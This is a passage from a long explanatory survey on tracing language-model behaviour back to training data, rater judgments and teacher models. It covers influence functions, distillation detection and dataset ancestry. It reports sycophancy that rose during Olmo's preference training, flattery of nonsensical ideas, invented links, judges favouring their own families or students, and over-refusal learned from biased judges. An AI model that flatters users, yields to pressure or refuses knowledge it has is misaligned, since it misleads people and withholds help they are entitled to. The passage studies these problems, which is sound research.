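| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Blank and colleagues conclude that a developer could remove over 70% of Olmo's preference data without reducing its sycophancy. This is true if the remaining 75,000 pairs all come from delta learning. Removing the delta-learning pairs first would reduce sycophancy much more, since the rate was 21% with judged pairs. To do this, a developer needs to know each pair's source but doesn't need to identify which pairs look suspicious.

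Filtering has also worked poorly at Olmo's SFT stage. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a simplified version of Olmo 3 7B and tried several ways of finding the training examples that caused its behaviors, including AI raters, probes and methods related to influence functions. For most behaviors, none worked better than removing examples at random. Removing the 10% of documents that the methods flagged did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". The methods did work when the researchers mixed harmful examples into otherwise harmless data.

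### What openness made possible

Blank and colleagues used the copies of the model from each stage to trace the increase to DPO, then used the separate data sources to trace it to delta learning. They could work out the teachers' average sycophancy for the judged pairs because they knew how many answers each model had written. They could not do this for Tülu 3's original data, which does not specify which model wrote each answer. A provenance record should therefore name the model that wrote each answer, including the rejected ones.

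Retraining was also feasible because the behavior arose late in training. The DPO stage for the 7-billion-parameter model used 16 GPUs. Training the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model from scratch took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, so few outside groups could test a pretraining explanation by retraining.

Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* examines Olmo's preference data for other problems and reports that DPO on this data made models less robust to certain harmful requests. Ettinger and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. During DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on one set of disguised harmful requests fell from 80.9% to 72.5%, although its average safety score hardly changed.

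None of this traces the sycophancy back to the people whose judgments shaped the teachers. Alibaba's raters may have rewarded Qwen3-32B for deferring to users, or larger models may respond more to objections. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to retrain Qwen3-32B on different ratings, and only Alibaba has the data to do that.

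## Estimating which human ratings shaped a judge

A developer that still has a judge's original ratings can measure how each rating affected the judge by removing it and retraining. For the roughly 10,000 rated pairs in HelpSteer2, this would take about 10,000 training runs, or several times that many to average out chance differences between runs. Influence functions estimate the same effects from a single trained model. They come from statistics, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) credits Koh and Liang with adapting them to neural networks in 2017.

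### The formula, with ten ratings

Training looks for the weights that minimize the loss, a number that grows as the judge's predictions of the ratings get worse. If one rating counted slightly more, the best weights would shift a little, and so would the judge's scores. For an output f, such as the score gap between two answers, the estimated effect of one extra copy of rating z is

Δf ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

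Removing the rating has the opposite effect. The last term, ∇ℓ(z), is the training gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the rating's pull on the weights. A rating that the judge already predicts confidently pulls weakly. H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the total loss curves around the best weights, or how firmly all the ratings together hold the weights in place. Multiplying by its inverse converts the pull into a change in the weights. The test gradient, ∇f, measures how the output changes when the weights move.

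One example is a linear reward model with one feature and one weight, w, that scores an answer as w times its length in hundreds of words. Ten raters each compare two answers, one 100 words longer than the other, and seven choose the longer one. The Bradley-Terry fit is w = ln(7/3) = 0.847, which gives the longer answer a 70% chance of winning.

We can estimate how much each rating affects the gap between two new answers that differ by 200 words. The gap is 2w, or 1.69, so the test gradient is 2. A vote for the longer answer has a training gradient of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, because the judge gave that outcome a probability of 0.7. A vote for the shorter answer has a gradient of 0.7. Each rating adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the Hessian, for a total of 2.1. An extra vote for the shorter answer therefore changes the gap by about −2 × 0.7 / 2.1 = −0.67.

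| Change to the ratings | Estimated change in gap | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vote for the longer answer | +0.29 | +0.27 |
| Remove a vote for the longer answer | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| Add a vote for the shorter answer | −0.67 | −0.58 |
| Remove a vote for the shorter answer | +0.67 | +0.81 |

A minority vote has more than twice the influence of a majority vote here. The estimates are rough because removing one vote in ten is a large change. With 1,000 ratings in the same proportions, the estimate for removing one vote for the shorter answer is within 0.2% of the true value.

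Adding up the estimates for individual votes can give a very wrong estimate for a group. The estimates for the three votes for the shorter answer add up to a 2.0 increase in the gap if all three are removed, but the remaining votes are unanimous, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

### Finding biased ratings in HH-RLHF

A judge built on a language model has far too many weights for the exact formula to be practical. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B by adjusting only 42 million added weights, but the Hessian for those weights still has nearly two quadrillion entries. They used an approximation that requires only the gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 ratings took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores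 then took 92 seconds.

To test the method, they took 15,000 ratings from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped some of them to imitate biased raters. They flipped 6.56% of the ratings to favor longer answers in one version, and 4.17% to favor sycophantic answers in another. The output f was the judge's total loss on test pairs chosen for the opposite bias, such as 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and short. A rating looked suspicious if giving it more weight would increase that loss.

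Influence functions scored a flipped rating as more suspicious than an unflipped one about 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Simpler detectors, based on the judge's uncertainty or on a rating's distance from the test pairs, did so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Influence functions also caught more flipped ratings than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did at the same rate of false alarms.

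Min and colleagues then searched the original, unflipped ratings. Human reviewers considered 47 of the 100 most suspicious ratings mislabeled, 38 correct and 15 ties, compared with 13 mislabeled in a random 100. The method is useful for deciding which ratings to recheck, but deleting everything it flags would remove more acceptable ratings than mislabeled ones.

"Mislabeled" here means that the reviewers disagreed with the original rater, who may sincerely have preferred the longer answer. The choice of test pairs also affects which raters look biased. A test set that favored long answers would make different raters look biased. Fifty test pairs were enough for good results, but they had to resemble the training data. With test pairs from HelpSteer2, the 80% figure fell to 62%.

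### From ratings to raters and datasets

An auditor can estimate a rater's influence by adding up the scores of that person's ratings, but only if the dataset records who gave each rating. MultiPref records this for 227 annotators. *RE-PO* (2025) used MultiPref to estimate each annotator's reliability during training and give unreliable annotators less weight. This raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of a Llama 3 8B model from 36.7% to 41.1%. Most annotators got high reliability scores, but a smaller group scored well below them.

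A reliable rater may still have little influence on the judge if they always vote with a large majority. As in the 60–40 example, we also can't tell from a low reliability score whether a rater was careless or had unusual values.

*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) values whole datasets. A dataset's Shapley value is the change in a model's performance from adding that dataset, averaged over the possible combinations of the others. Nine datasets have 512 combinations, so the paper estimates the results for many of them instead of training every model. Several of the nine contributed almost nothing. Performance was scored by one of three reward models, and the values were broadly similar across all three. But Cui and colleagues trained one of these judges, UltraRM, partly on GPT-4's scores, so a dataset could receive a high value by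 agreeing with GPT-4.

Influence also depends on the model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that some preference pairs help one model and harm another. A developer that changes its base model therefore can't reuse the old influence scores, even if the ratings are the same.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

Neural networks usually violate the formula's assumptions. Developers rarely train them to a minimum of the loss, and the Hessian may have no usable inverse. The standard fix is to add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, but this also changes what the formula estimates.

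Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence-function estimates by removing a grammatical pattern or a fact from the training text of small GPT-2-style models and retraining them. On average, the highest-ranked examples were relevant to the missing knowledge, but many did not contain the pattern or fact itself. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which plain keyword search was better at finding the text that supported a fact.

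Redundancy causes further errors. If 1,000 ratings teach a judge the same thing, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a low score even though the group matters a lot. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, warns of this problem and tests its method by training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. This was possible because each model had only 67 million parameters.

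### Goodfire's predictions for a whole dataset

Goodfire's method predicts the effect of a preference dataset before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Olmo 3's preference data. The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo's SFT examples, then ran the preferred and rejected answers through the resulting model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features, to identify the concepts present in each answer. They then grouped related features into clusters and compared how often each cluster appeared in preferred and rejected answers. They predicted that DPO would strengthen the clusters more common in preferred answers.

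They then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9). That figure is neither the share of a model's behaviors that the method can predict nor a measure of any single rating's effect. For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. Many of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

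The method found problems that few people would think to test for, including flattery in response to nonsensical physics ideas and invented links on sensitive topics. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four such behaviors, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. To stop the model writing one strange genre of fan fiction, they removed matching preference pairs, but DPO still strengthened the behavior somewhat. The SFT data contained a much larger group of similar examples, so the preference pairs were not the only source.

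The R² of 0.9 also comes from answers to prompts in the preference dataset, and may not hold for other conversations. In Goodfire's tests, general sycophancy hardly changed during DPO, whereas Blank and colleagues saw Olmo give in to objections far more often. The two studies used different base models and tests. But few of Olmo's preference pairs contain an objection, so features of the preferred answers may predict this behavior poorly.

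With human ratings in place of Olmo's model-made preferences, the method could show what the raters as a group were teaching.

### The chain rule from a rating to a student

A rating affects a student by changing the judge, which changes the labels, which change the student. The chain rule from calculus multiplies these effects and adds up the results for all the pairs that the judge labeled:

effect on student ≈ Σᵢ (∂gᵢ/∂z) × (∂Lᵢ/∂gᵢ) × (∂f/∂Lᵢ)

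Here z is the weight of the original rating, gᵢ is the judge's score gap for pair i, Lᵢ is the pair's label, and f is one of the student's outputs. The first factor is the influence function from the start of this section. The second depends on the rule for turning scores into labels. The third is an influence function for the student.

In the length example, removing a vote for the shorter answer raises the judge's gap on the new pair by an estimated 0.67. If the judge passes on its probability as a soft label, the label is 0.845. The Bradley-Terry curve has a slope of 0.845 × 0.155 = 0.131 there, so removing the vote raises the label by about 0.087. If a student learns its gap from this label alone and fits it perfectly, the change in the label is divided by the same slope, and the student's gap also rises by 0.67.

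Under the rule "choose the higher score", the label is "longer" for any positive gap, so the slope is zero and the formula gives all ten ratings zero influence on the student. But removing five of the seven votes for the longer answer would flip the label, because the shorter answer would then have a 3–2 majority.

Removing very little data can cause such flips. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, applied an influence-style approximation to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks chatbots on Chatbot Arena. They found two votes, 0.003% of the data, whose removal changed which chatbot ranked first. They confirmed this by refitting the ranking without those votes, which takes little computing because the Bradley-Terry model has only one score per chatbot.

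In a large dataset, many abrupt flips can add up to a fairly smooth effect. Suppose a judge labels 300,000 pairs with gaps spread evenly between −3 and 3, and removing one rating raises every gap by 0.001. About 50 labels then flip. An auditor can find them by rescoring the pairs with the adjusted judge, then estimate their combined effect on the student. The auditor needs all the pairs, with their gaps as well as their final labels.

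### Errors that build up along the chain

Each estimated link adds error. When Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested fast approximations on a very small language model, the best one had a rank correlation of 0.61 with a slower, more exact calculation. If the estimates for two links each correlate 0.6 with the true effects, and the links and their errors are unrelated, the product of the estimates correlates only about 0.36 with the true product. With four links, the correlation drops to about 0.13.

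Influence can also pass through shared weights. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) extended the formula to trace a fine-tuned model's predictions back to its pretraining data, and Bao and colleagues adapted this to larger language models. Their version uses an inverse Hessian for each of the two stages and assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Under suitable settings, it found the sources of facts better than the one-stage formula did, but the results were still "far from perfect". An influential example also need not support the behavior it influences. In one case, a model answered that fortune cookies came from China, although the most influential article stated that they were not a Chinese tradition.

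That method covers how pretraining text shaped a judge and how a judge shaped a student that continues from its weights, but not influence passed through labels, which connect models that may share no weights.

Reinforcement learning makes the last link harder to estimate, because the student's answers change as it learns. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behavior in Qwen2.5 1.5B by giving a bonus reward to some early answers that contained a nonsense word. In a closely matched earlier setup, removing the rewarded answers and retraining had weakened the behavior in all three runs, while removing random answers had no effect. The rewarded answers therefore did contribute to the behavior, and attribution methods should have been able to identify them.

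They picked out the responsible training steps at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking steps by gradient size, without any reference to the behavior, worked about as well. Both mostly identified the steps in which the model had learned anything at all. For individual answers, the results changed from run to run, and even between two batches of answers from the same model. One measure was 0.624 in the first batch and 0.526 in the second, where 0.5 is chance. A developer would need to repeat such an analysis several times before trusting it.

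### Traces of a teacher's training data in its student

No published study appears to trace a language model's behavior through an AI judge to the human ratings that trained the judge. The closest work is privacy research on whether a student model reveals its teacher's training data.

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) trained teacher models on one dataset and student models on the teachers' predicted probabilities for another. To infer whether an example was in the teacher's data, they trained many teacher-student chains, some with the example and some without, and checked which group the student they were testing resembled more. For many examples, this worked nearly as well on the student as on the teacher. They could tell with 73% accuracy whether a teacher had trained on a photo of a red parrot by looking at its predictions for ten other pictures,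 only two of them of birds.

So a single training example can leave a detectable trace one generation later, but detecting that an example was present is easier than measuring how it changed the student's behavior. These students also learned from full probabilities, which carry more information than a judge's choice between two answers.

In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) found similar traces when a student learns to match a teacher's word probabilities on the student's own answers. The student revealed records that the researchers had given the teacher to consult during the student's training, not the teacher's original training data.

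### What a developer would have to keep

*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) shows how good records help. For models that make predictions from tables, it links a behavior to the synthetic training tasks that influenced it, and those tasks to the known process that generated them, then checks the estimates by removing tasks and retraining. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), which concerns synthetic speech, argues that attribution becomes ambiguous once a developer discards the record of how its data was produced. Partial records can also be insufficient. Nautiyal's training logs held only hashes, short codes computed from the answers, so the analysis of individual answers had to use newly generated ones.

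For a chain of judges, the calculation would require these records:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Every human rating, with the prompt, both answers and a code for the rater | Estimating the influence of ratings and raters |
| The judge's starting and final weights and its training settings | Linking the ratings to the judge |
| The text of every answer judged, the judge's instructions and scores, and the labeling rule | Linking the judge to its labels and finding those close to flipping |
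| The student's starting and final weights, training settings and data order | Linking the labels to the student |
| For reinforcement learning, saved copies of the student and its answers and scores at each step | Following a student whose answers change during training |
| Human ratings that no model in the chain trained on | Choosing which behavior to explain and checking the result |

The developer would need the same records for every later generation. Without the first two, the calculation has to start partway along the chain. For Zephyr, it would start with GPT-4's stored scores and estimate which of them shaped the student.

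A developer with all these records could also rerun a small version of the whole chain with and without one group of raters. This avoids the approximations in the formula and captures abrupt flips and group effects. The developer would need several runs for each group to separate the raters' influence from chance, and the result might not hold for the full-sized models.

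## Identifying a model's teachers from its behaviour

Outsiders rarely have any of these records. A company may release a model's weights, or only let people prompt it, without disclosing which other models supplied its training data. Researchers have therefore tried to identify a model's teachers from its behaviour. The activation probes in the owl experiment required the teachers' weights, but most of the methods below need only text, or the probabilities a model assigns to text.

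### Matching grammar instead of words

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained copies of GPT-2 to summarize articles, answer questions or follow instructions. Each copy learned from one of five teachers: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral or Gemma 2 9B. Comparing a student's answers with each teacher's, by shared words or by meaning, was barely better than guessing at identifying the teacher. Checking which teacher assigned the highest probability to the student's text was also unreliable. Gemma, for example, assigned low probability to its own student's film-review summaries.

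The researchers then replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "A gripping story about" and "the main reason for" both become determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. They trained a simple classifier to recognize the teachers by the 50 most common of these patterns and applied it to the students' answers. It identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time on seven datasets, where chance is 20%. A classifier that used short sequences of words did only a little worse, at 44% to 68%. Words therefore carry some trace of the teacher that a plain similarity score misses.

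The classifier always picks one of the five candidates, so its answer is wrong whenever the real teacher is not among them.

### What a model has moved toward

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier checkpoint of the same line, called the reference. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and measure how much more predictable the student finds them than the reference does:

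score = ℓ(reference, answer) − ℓ(student, answer)

Here ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means the answer is more predictable to the model. Suppose the reference has a value of 1.10 on candidate A's answers and the student has 0.80, which gives a score of 0.30. On candidate B's answers the values are 0.55 and 0.50, which gives a score of 0.05. B's answers are more predictable than A's to both models, probably because B writes simply, but training moved the student toward A.

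Rawat and colleagues tested this method on 19 students they had trained, each with a single teacher, and gave it four candidate teachers to choose from. It identified the right teacher every time, while the student's probabilities without a reference did so for only two of the 19 students. In one set of runs, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it.

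Two conditions limit these results. The seven public models had learned from R1's written-out reasoning, and the method failed on all of them when the researchers scored only R1's final answers. Outsiders can't collect the full reasoning of many commercial models because it is hidden. The reference also has to resemble the student. For chat models that had learned from GPT-OSS-120B, an earlier chat model worked as a reference and a pretrained model did not.

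### Tests with the true teacher removed

An auditor usually doesn't know whether the real teacher is among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues therefore look at the gap between the two highest-scoring candidates. They report a teacher only if the gap is significantly above a threshold on two separate sets of prompts and the same candidate leads on both.

With a threshold set using other students of the same teachers, the test detected the true teacher for 13 of the 19 students. When the true teacher was removed from the list, the test never picked a substitute. All six misses were students of Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning and left a fainter trace. Results were worse when the threshold came only from students of other teachers, with the test picking a false substitute for five of the 19. An auditor who suspects an unfamiliar teacher would therefore have trouble choosing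 a threshold.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer.

The preview version of QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released in November 2024, was a good reference for the final model. Compared with that version, QwQ-32B had moved most toward DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, two months before QwQ-32B. The dates and the scores are both consistent with Alibaba having trained QwQ-32B on R1's outputs.

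If so, some of what Olmo 3 learned from QwQ-32B would have come from R1, even though Olmo's records list them as separate teachers.

DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview. A second test also pointed to o1. Because o1 uses unusual characters, the researchers replaced them with plain codes and measured how much less familiar o1's text became to each model. Familiarity fell by 0.057 to 0.073 for students they had trained on o1's output, by at most 0.037 for models with no known link to o1, and by 0.937 for R1.

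That last figure may be inflated. The reference for R1 was a much older and smaller DeepSeek model, which would raise the figure if it handles unusual characters badly. Also, one of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of training on American models' outputs.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS are weaker still, because no suitable earlier checkpoint exists. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest when the reference was GPT-2 XL, from 2019. All of these models may have learned from o1, so the ranking cannot show which one taught which. Rawat and colleagues call all three analyses preliminary.

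### Teachers that remain visible after further training

Developers often keep training a model after it has learned from a teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 public models that descend from two small Qwen models trained on R1's answers. Other groups had since trained them further, and in ten cases this training used no new R1 text.

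Their method, SCOUT, again uses parts of speech and needs only current text. It builds an average profile of each candidate's grammar and measures the student's distance from each profile. It then tests whether that distance is unusually small compared with the other candidates' distances from the same profile. Suppose a student is 0.30 from A and 0.32 from B, while the other candidates average 0.31 from A and 0.42 from B. The student is slightly closer to A than to B, but its distance from A is about average. Its distance from B is well below average, so SCOUT picks B.

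| Method | Correct on two sets of mathematics prompts | Correct on two sets of conversation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 of 12 | 12 and 12 of 12 |
| Reference-based, original Qwen as reference | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| Reference-based, R1-trained parent as reference | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |

In the third row, the auditor has picked the wrong checkpoint. The parent had already moved toward R1, so comparing its descendants with it hides most of the shift. SCOUT correctly found that the two original Qwen models had not learned from R1. But all 12 descendants share one teacher with a distinctive style, so the perfect score may not hold for other teachers. SCOUT can decline to name a teacher, and Jang and colleagues caution that a candidate may still have supplied training data in such cases.

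### Students that claim to be their teacher

Experiments in 2026 showed that a model can learn to call itself Claude from text that never mentions Claude. People often take such a claim as evidence that the model learned from Claude. In the experiments, researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday prompts from several commercial models, removed every example that named a model or a company, and trained open models on the rest. They then asked the trained models questions such as "who do you work for lol".

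The pretrained version of Olmo 3 32B claimed to be Claude 2.8% of the time after training on answers written by people, and 52.8% of the time after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. This is probably because its pretraining text contains conversations with Claude, from which it learned both how Claude writes and what Claude calls itself. Newer teachers had less effect on average, perhaps because their style is less common in that text. Rewriting Sonnet's answers in "caveman" English removed nearly all the effect in two of three models.

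The same experiments show why such claims are poor evidence of a model's teachers. Training on the human-written answers raised the rate at which Olmo claimed to be a GPT model from 25.6% to 45.5%, even though the data contained no GPT output. Later training can also stop a model from making a correct claim.

A follow-up separated a teacher's identity from its style by having GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini imitate one another. Across 36 training runs, the students' writing moved about 11 percentage points toward the imitated model, as measured by a classifier, but their claims to be that model rose by only 0.3 points. Claims to be the model that wrote the answers stayed 17.7 points above the level for human-written data. Something other than the imitated style therefore carries the identity, but the experiments don't establish what. DeepSeek-V3.1 was a partial exception to this pattern, as it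 shifted toward claiming to be Claude when Gemini imitated Claude. Most settings had only one training run.

### Preference leakage

Traces of a teacher also affect how judges score its students. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines its title term as a judge giving a student inflated scores because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. The judge and that model count as related if they are the same model, if one inherited from the other through training, or if they belong to the same family.

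The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained a separate student on each set of answers and had the three models judge the students against one another. For two judges and their students, the leakage score is

½ × [(w₁ − m₁)/m₁ + (w₂ − m₂)/m₂]

where w₁ is the win rate that the first judge gives its own student, m₁ is the average win rate that the two judges give that student, and w₂ and m₂ are the same for the second. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other's 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

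With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Students built on Qwen 2.5 14B showed a similar pattern. Both high scores involve Gemini. The formula measures only how far two judges disagree, so Gemini alone could have produced these results by favoring its own student while the other two judges were neutral.

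Another check avoided this problem by using comparisons that people had labeled. GPT-4 wrongly preferred answers from models trained on GPT output 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data:

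| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer had learned from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the two middle "writer" rows, a student of the judge wrote the training data for a second student. The judge's bias toward the second student was almost as large as its bias toward the first, so a judge can favor a model that was never trained on the judge's own text.

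Leakage was much smaller, at 5.2%, when GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between answers and the students learned from those choices through DPO. This setup is closest to a chain of AI judges. The judges seem to respond mostly to style, since rewriting the students' answers to neutralize it cut one score from 17.5% to 9.0%. But they could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so asking them to do so is not a useful check.

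*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tested an AI dental hygiene coach, found no such bias. It compared Claude and GPT as judges of two students trained on Claude's text, and Claude's scores did not become consistently more favorable as the amount of that text grew. However, the smallest training set had 1,000 examples. Rawat and colleagues could identify a teacher after 32 examples, so any bias may have been present from the start.

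### Ability and answer order can look like family preference

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favor models from their own family even when neither was trained on the other's output. Judges from four families compared answers from the same four families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge scored its own answers.

The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. That mostly measures which family writes the best answers, and its correlation with ability was 0.95. Awuni and colleagues instead compare the support that one family's answers receive from different judges:

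| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Family preference | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi judges favor their own families equally, but the obvious measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair because Qwen's answers are strong and Yi's are weak. Judges' overall preference for their own families remained when the researchers controlled for people's verdicts on the same answers.

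Answer order is another source of error. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Random inconsistency can't explain a rate above 50%, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time will change its choice with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Gemma's rate fits a judge that picks whichever answer comes first about 88% of the time. If an auditor always showed the answer from Gemma's own family first, this bias would look like an extreme preference for that family. Averaging over both orders cancels the bias, but it also turns every reversed pair into a tie, so the preferences in the table may be too low.

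Familiarity may explain part of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. Judges gave each token of that text about twice the probability they gave tokens of other text, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Shared training material could also make text familiar across brands. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* that some related models, when judging image captions, favored one another's captions, possibly because they shared components and training data.

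### Why agreement between related judges is weak evidence

Since judges often share mistakes, a new judge's close agreement with an older one is weak evidence that it still reflects the original raters' values. Suppose each judge matches the raters on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the judges agree with each other on 68% of pairs, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If they are related and the second judge repeats three-quarters of the first one's errors, they agree on 90% of pairs, but when they agree they are right only 83% of the time, which is little better than the 80% expected from one judge alone.

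Choosing judges from different companies is not enough to fix this. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with an AI judge deciding which answers earned a reward. They set each judge to accept an answer only if it was very confident the answer was correct. One judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training on that judge's verdicts, Llama 3.1 8B refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals of former states it had known, but it still named the capitals of present-day countries.

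Judges from four labs shared this doubt. When one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Letting five judges vote still led the two student models to refuse 85% and 95% of the capitals. The models' overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem. Yue and Vance could find it because capitals have known answers, which moral questions often lack.

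### What the name of a teacher leaves out

All of these methods identify a model, but not the people who helped train it. An auditor who learns that a chatbot was trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers knows which company to ask for records, but not who rated answers for R1.

The name a student model gives itself is also a poor guide to its values. In the identity experiments, a large Qwen chat model trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers claimed to be Claude 40% of the time. But in all five of its answers about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China, while Claude described Taiwan's status as contested.

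The methods look for models whose text a student imitated, and could easily miss a judge that only scored or ranked answers. For Zephyr, they might identify GPT-3.5, which wrote its SFT examples, but miss GPT-4, its judge.

Few tests have involved several teachers. Rawat and colleagues designed their method for one teacher in the last stage of training. They saw a teacher's trace in a coding model that had learned from several, but they don't know which model the method would identify if one teacher wrote the answers and another rewrote them. The caveman experiment suggests that rewriting can hide the original author.

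Evidence across several generations is even more limited. The 12 descendants of R1's students were later versions of the same two models, not new students that had learned from them. Li and colleagues trained a student's student, but they measured the judge's bias toward it and did not try to identify its teachers. If R1 taught QwQ-32B and QwQ-32B taught Olmo, a search of Olmo's text might point to either R1 or QwQ-32B. Jang and colleagues warn that models linked in this way can write too similarly to tell apart.

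## Dataset family trees, disclosure laws and record formats

If developers recorded the right information, their documents could identify the people behind a model's teachers, which behavioral tests cannot do. Researchers have already reconstructed part of the ancestry of public training data from its documentation, and laws in the European Union and California now require developers to publish some of the missing information.

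### How AI agents rebuilt the ancestry of 83 datasets

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) started from 83 widely used text datasets for post-training, the stages after pretraining such as SFT and reinforcement learning. They used AI agents to trace each dataset to the earlier ones it came from, then to trace those to their own sources, and so on. The resulting graph has 430 datasets and 971 links, where a link means that one dataset supplied material for another.

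The agents process each dataset in four steps:

1. They confirm that the dataset is on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets. Its release date is the date of the upload or of the accompanying paper, whichever is earlier.
2. One agent reads the dataset's description page and finds related papers, code and blog posts. Other agents fetch these and strip out irrelevant material.
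3. Several agents read what remains and list the datasets that went into this one, ignoring any that appear only as benchmarks or comparisons. For each source, they record its name, how the new dataset used it, how confident they are, and the supporting evidence.
4. A final agent merges duplicates, matches informal names to exact dataset identifiers, and adds the sources to the queue so that the process can repeat.

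Language models sometimes invent facts, so the last step includes checks. The agent deletes any link whose source is newer than the dataset that supposedly used it, and any low-confidence link without verifiable evidence. Human experts review other links that the agents were unsure about.

These checks are better at catching invented links than missing ones, and wrong links go unreviewed if the agents were confident in them. The date check can also delete a true link if someone used a dataset before its public release. Li and colleagues give no error rate for the finished graph, so the number of wrong links among the 971 is unknown.

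### A benchmark that arrived by two routes

The graph is useful for finding material that developers did not know they had inherited. Caco-1.3M, a training dataset for mathematical reasoning, does not list the Omni-MATH benchmark as a source, but two of its sources, DeepScaleR and Big-Math, contain problems from Omni-MATH. Li and colleagues compared the texts and found 1,672 of the benchmark's 4,406 problems (37.95%) in Caco-1.3M.

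A model trained on Caco-1.3M could therefore score well on Omni-MATH partly by remembering the problems. Those problems make up only about 0.1% of Caco-1.3M, so someone reading a sample of it would probably miss them. The researchers counted only exact matches, so reworded problems would add to the total.

They used the graph to decide where to look, but it can't show which route a given problem took. DeepScaleR contains 3,502 of the benchmark's problems and Big-Math contains 2,554, so at least 1,650 are in both.

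Sources can also look more independent than they are. The dataset open-instruct-v1 includes the older dataset Self-Instruct twice, once directly and once through Alpaca, which builds on it. As a result, 46.48% of open-instruct-v1 is redundant. An auditor who counted Self-Instruct and Alpaca as separate human sources would count the same few writers twice.

### Why GPT-4 is missing from the graph

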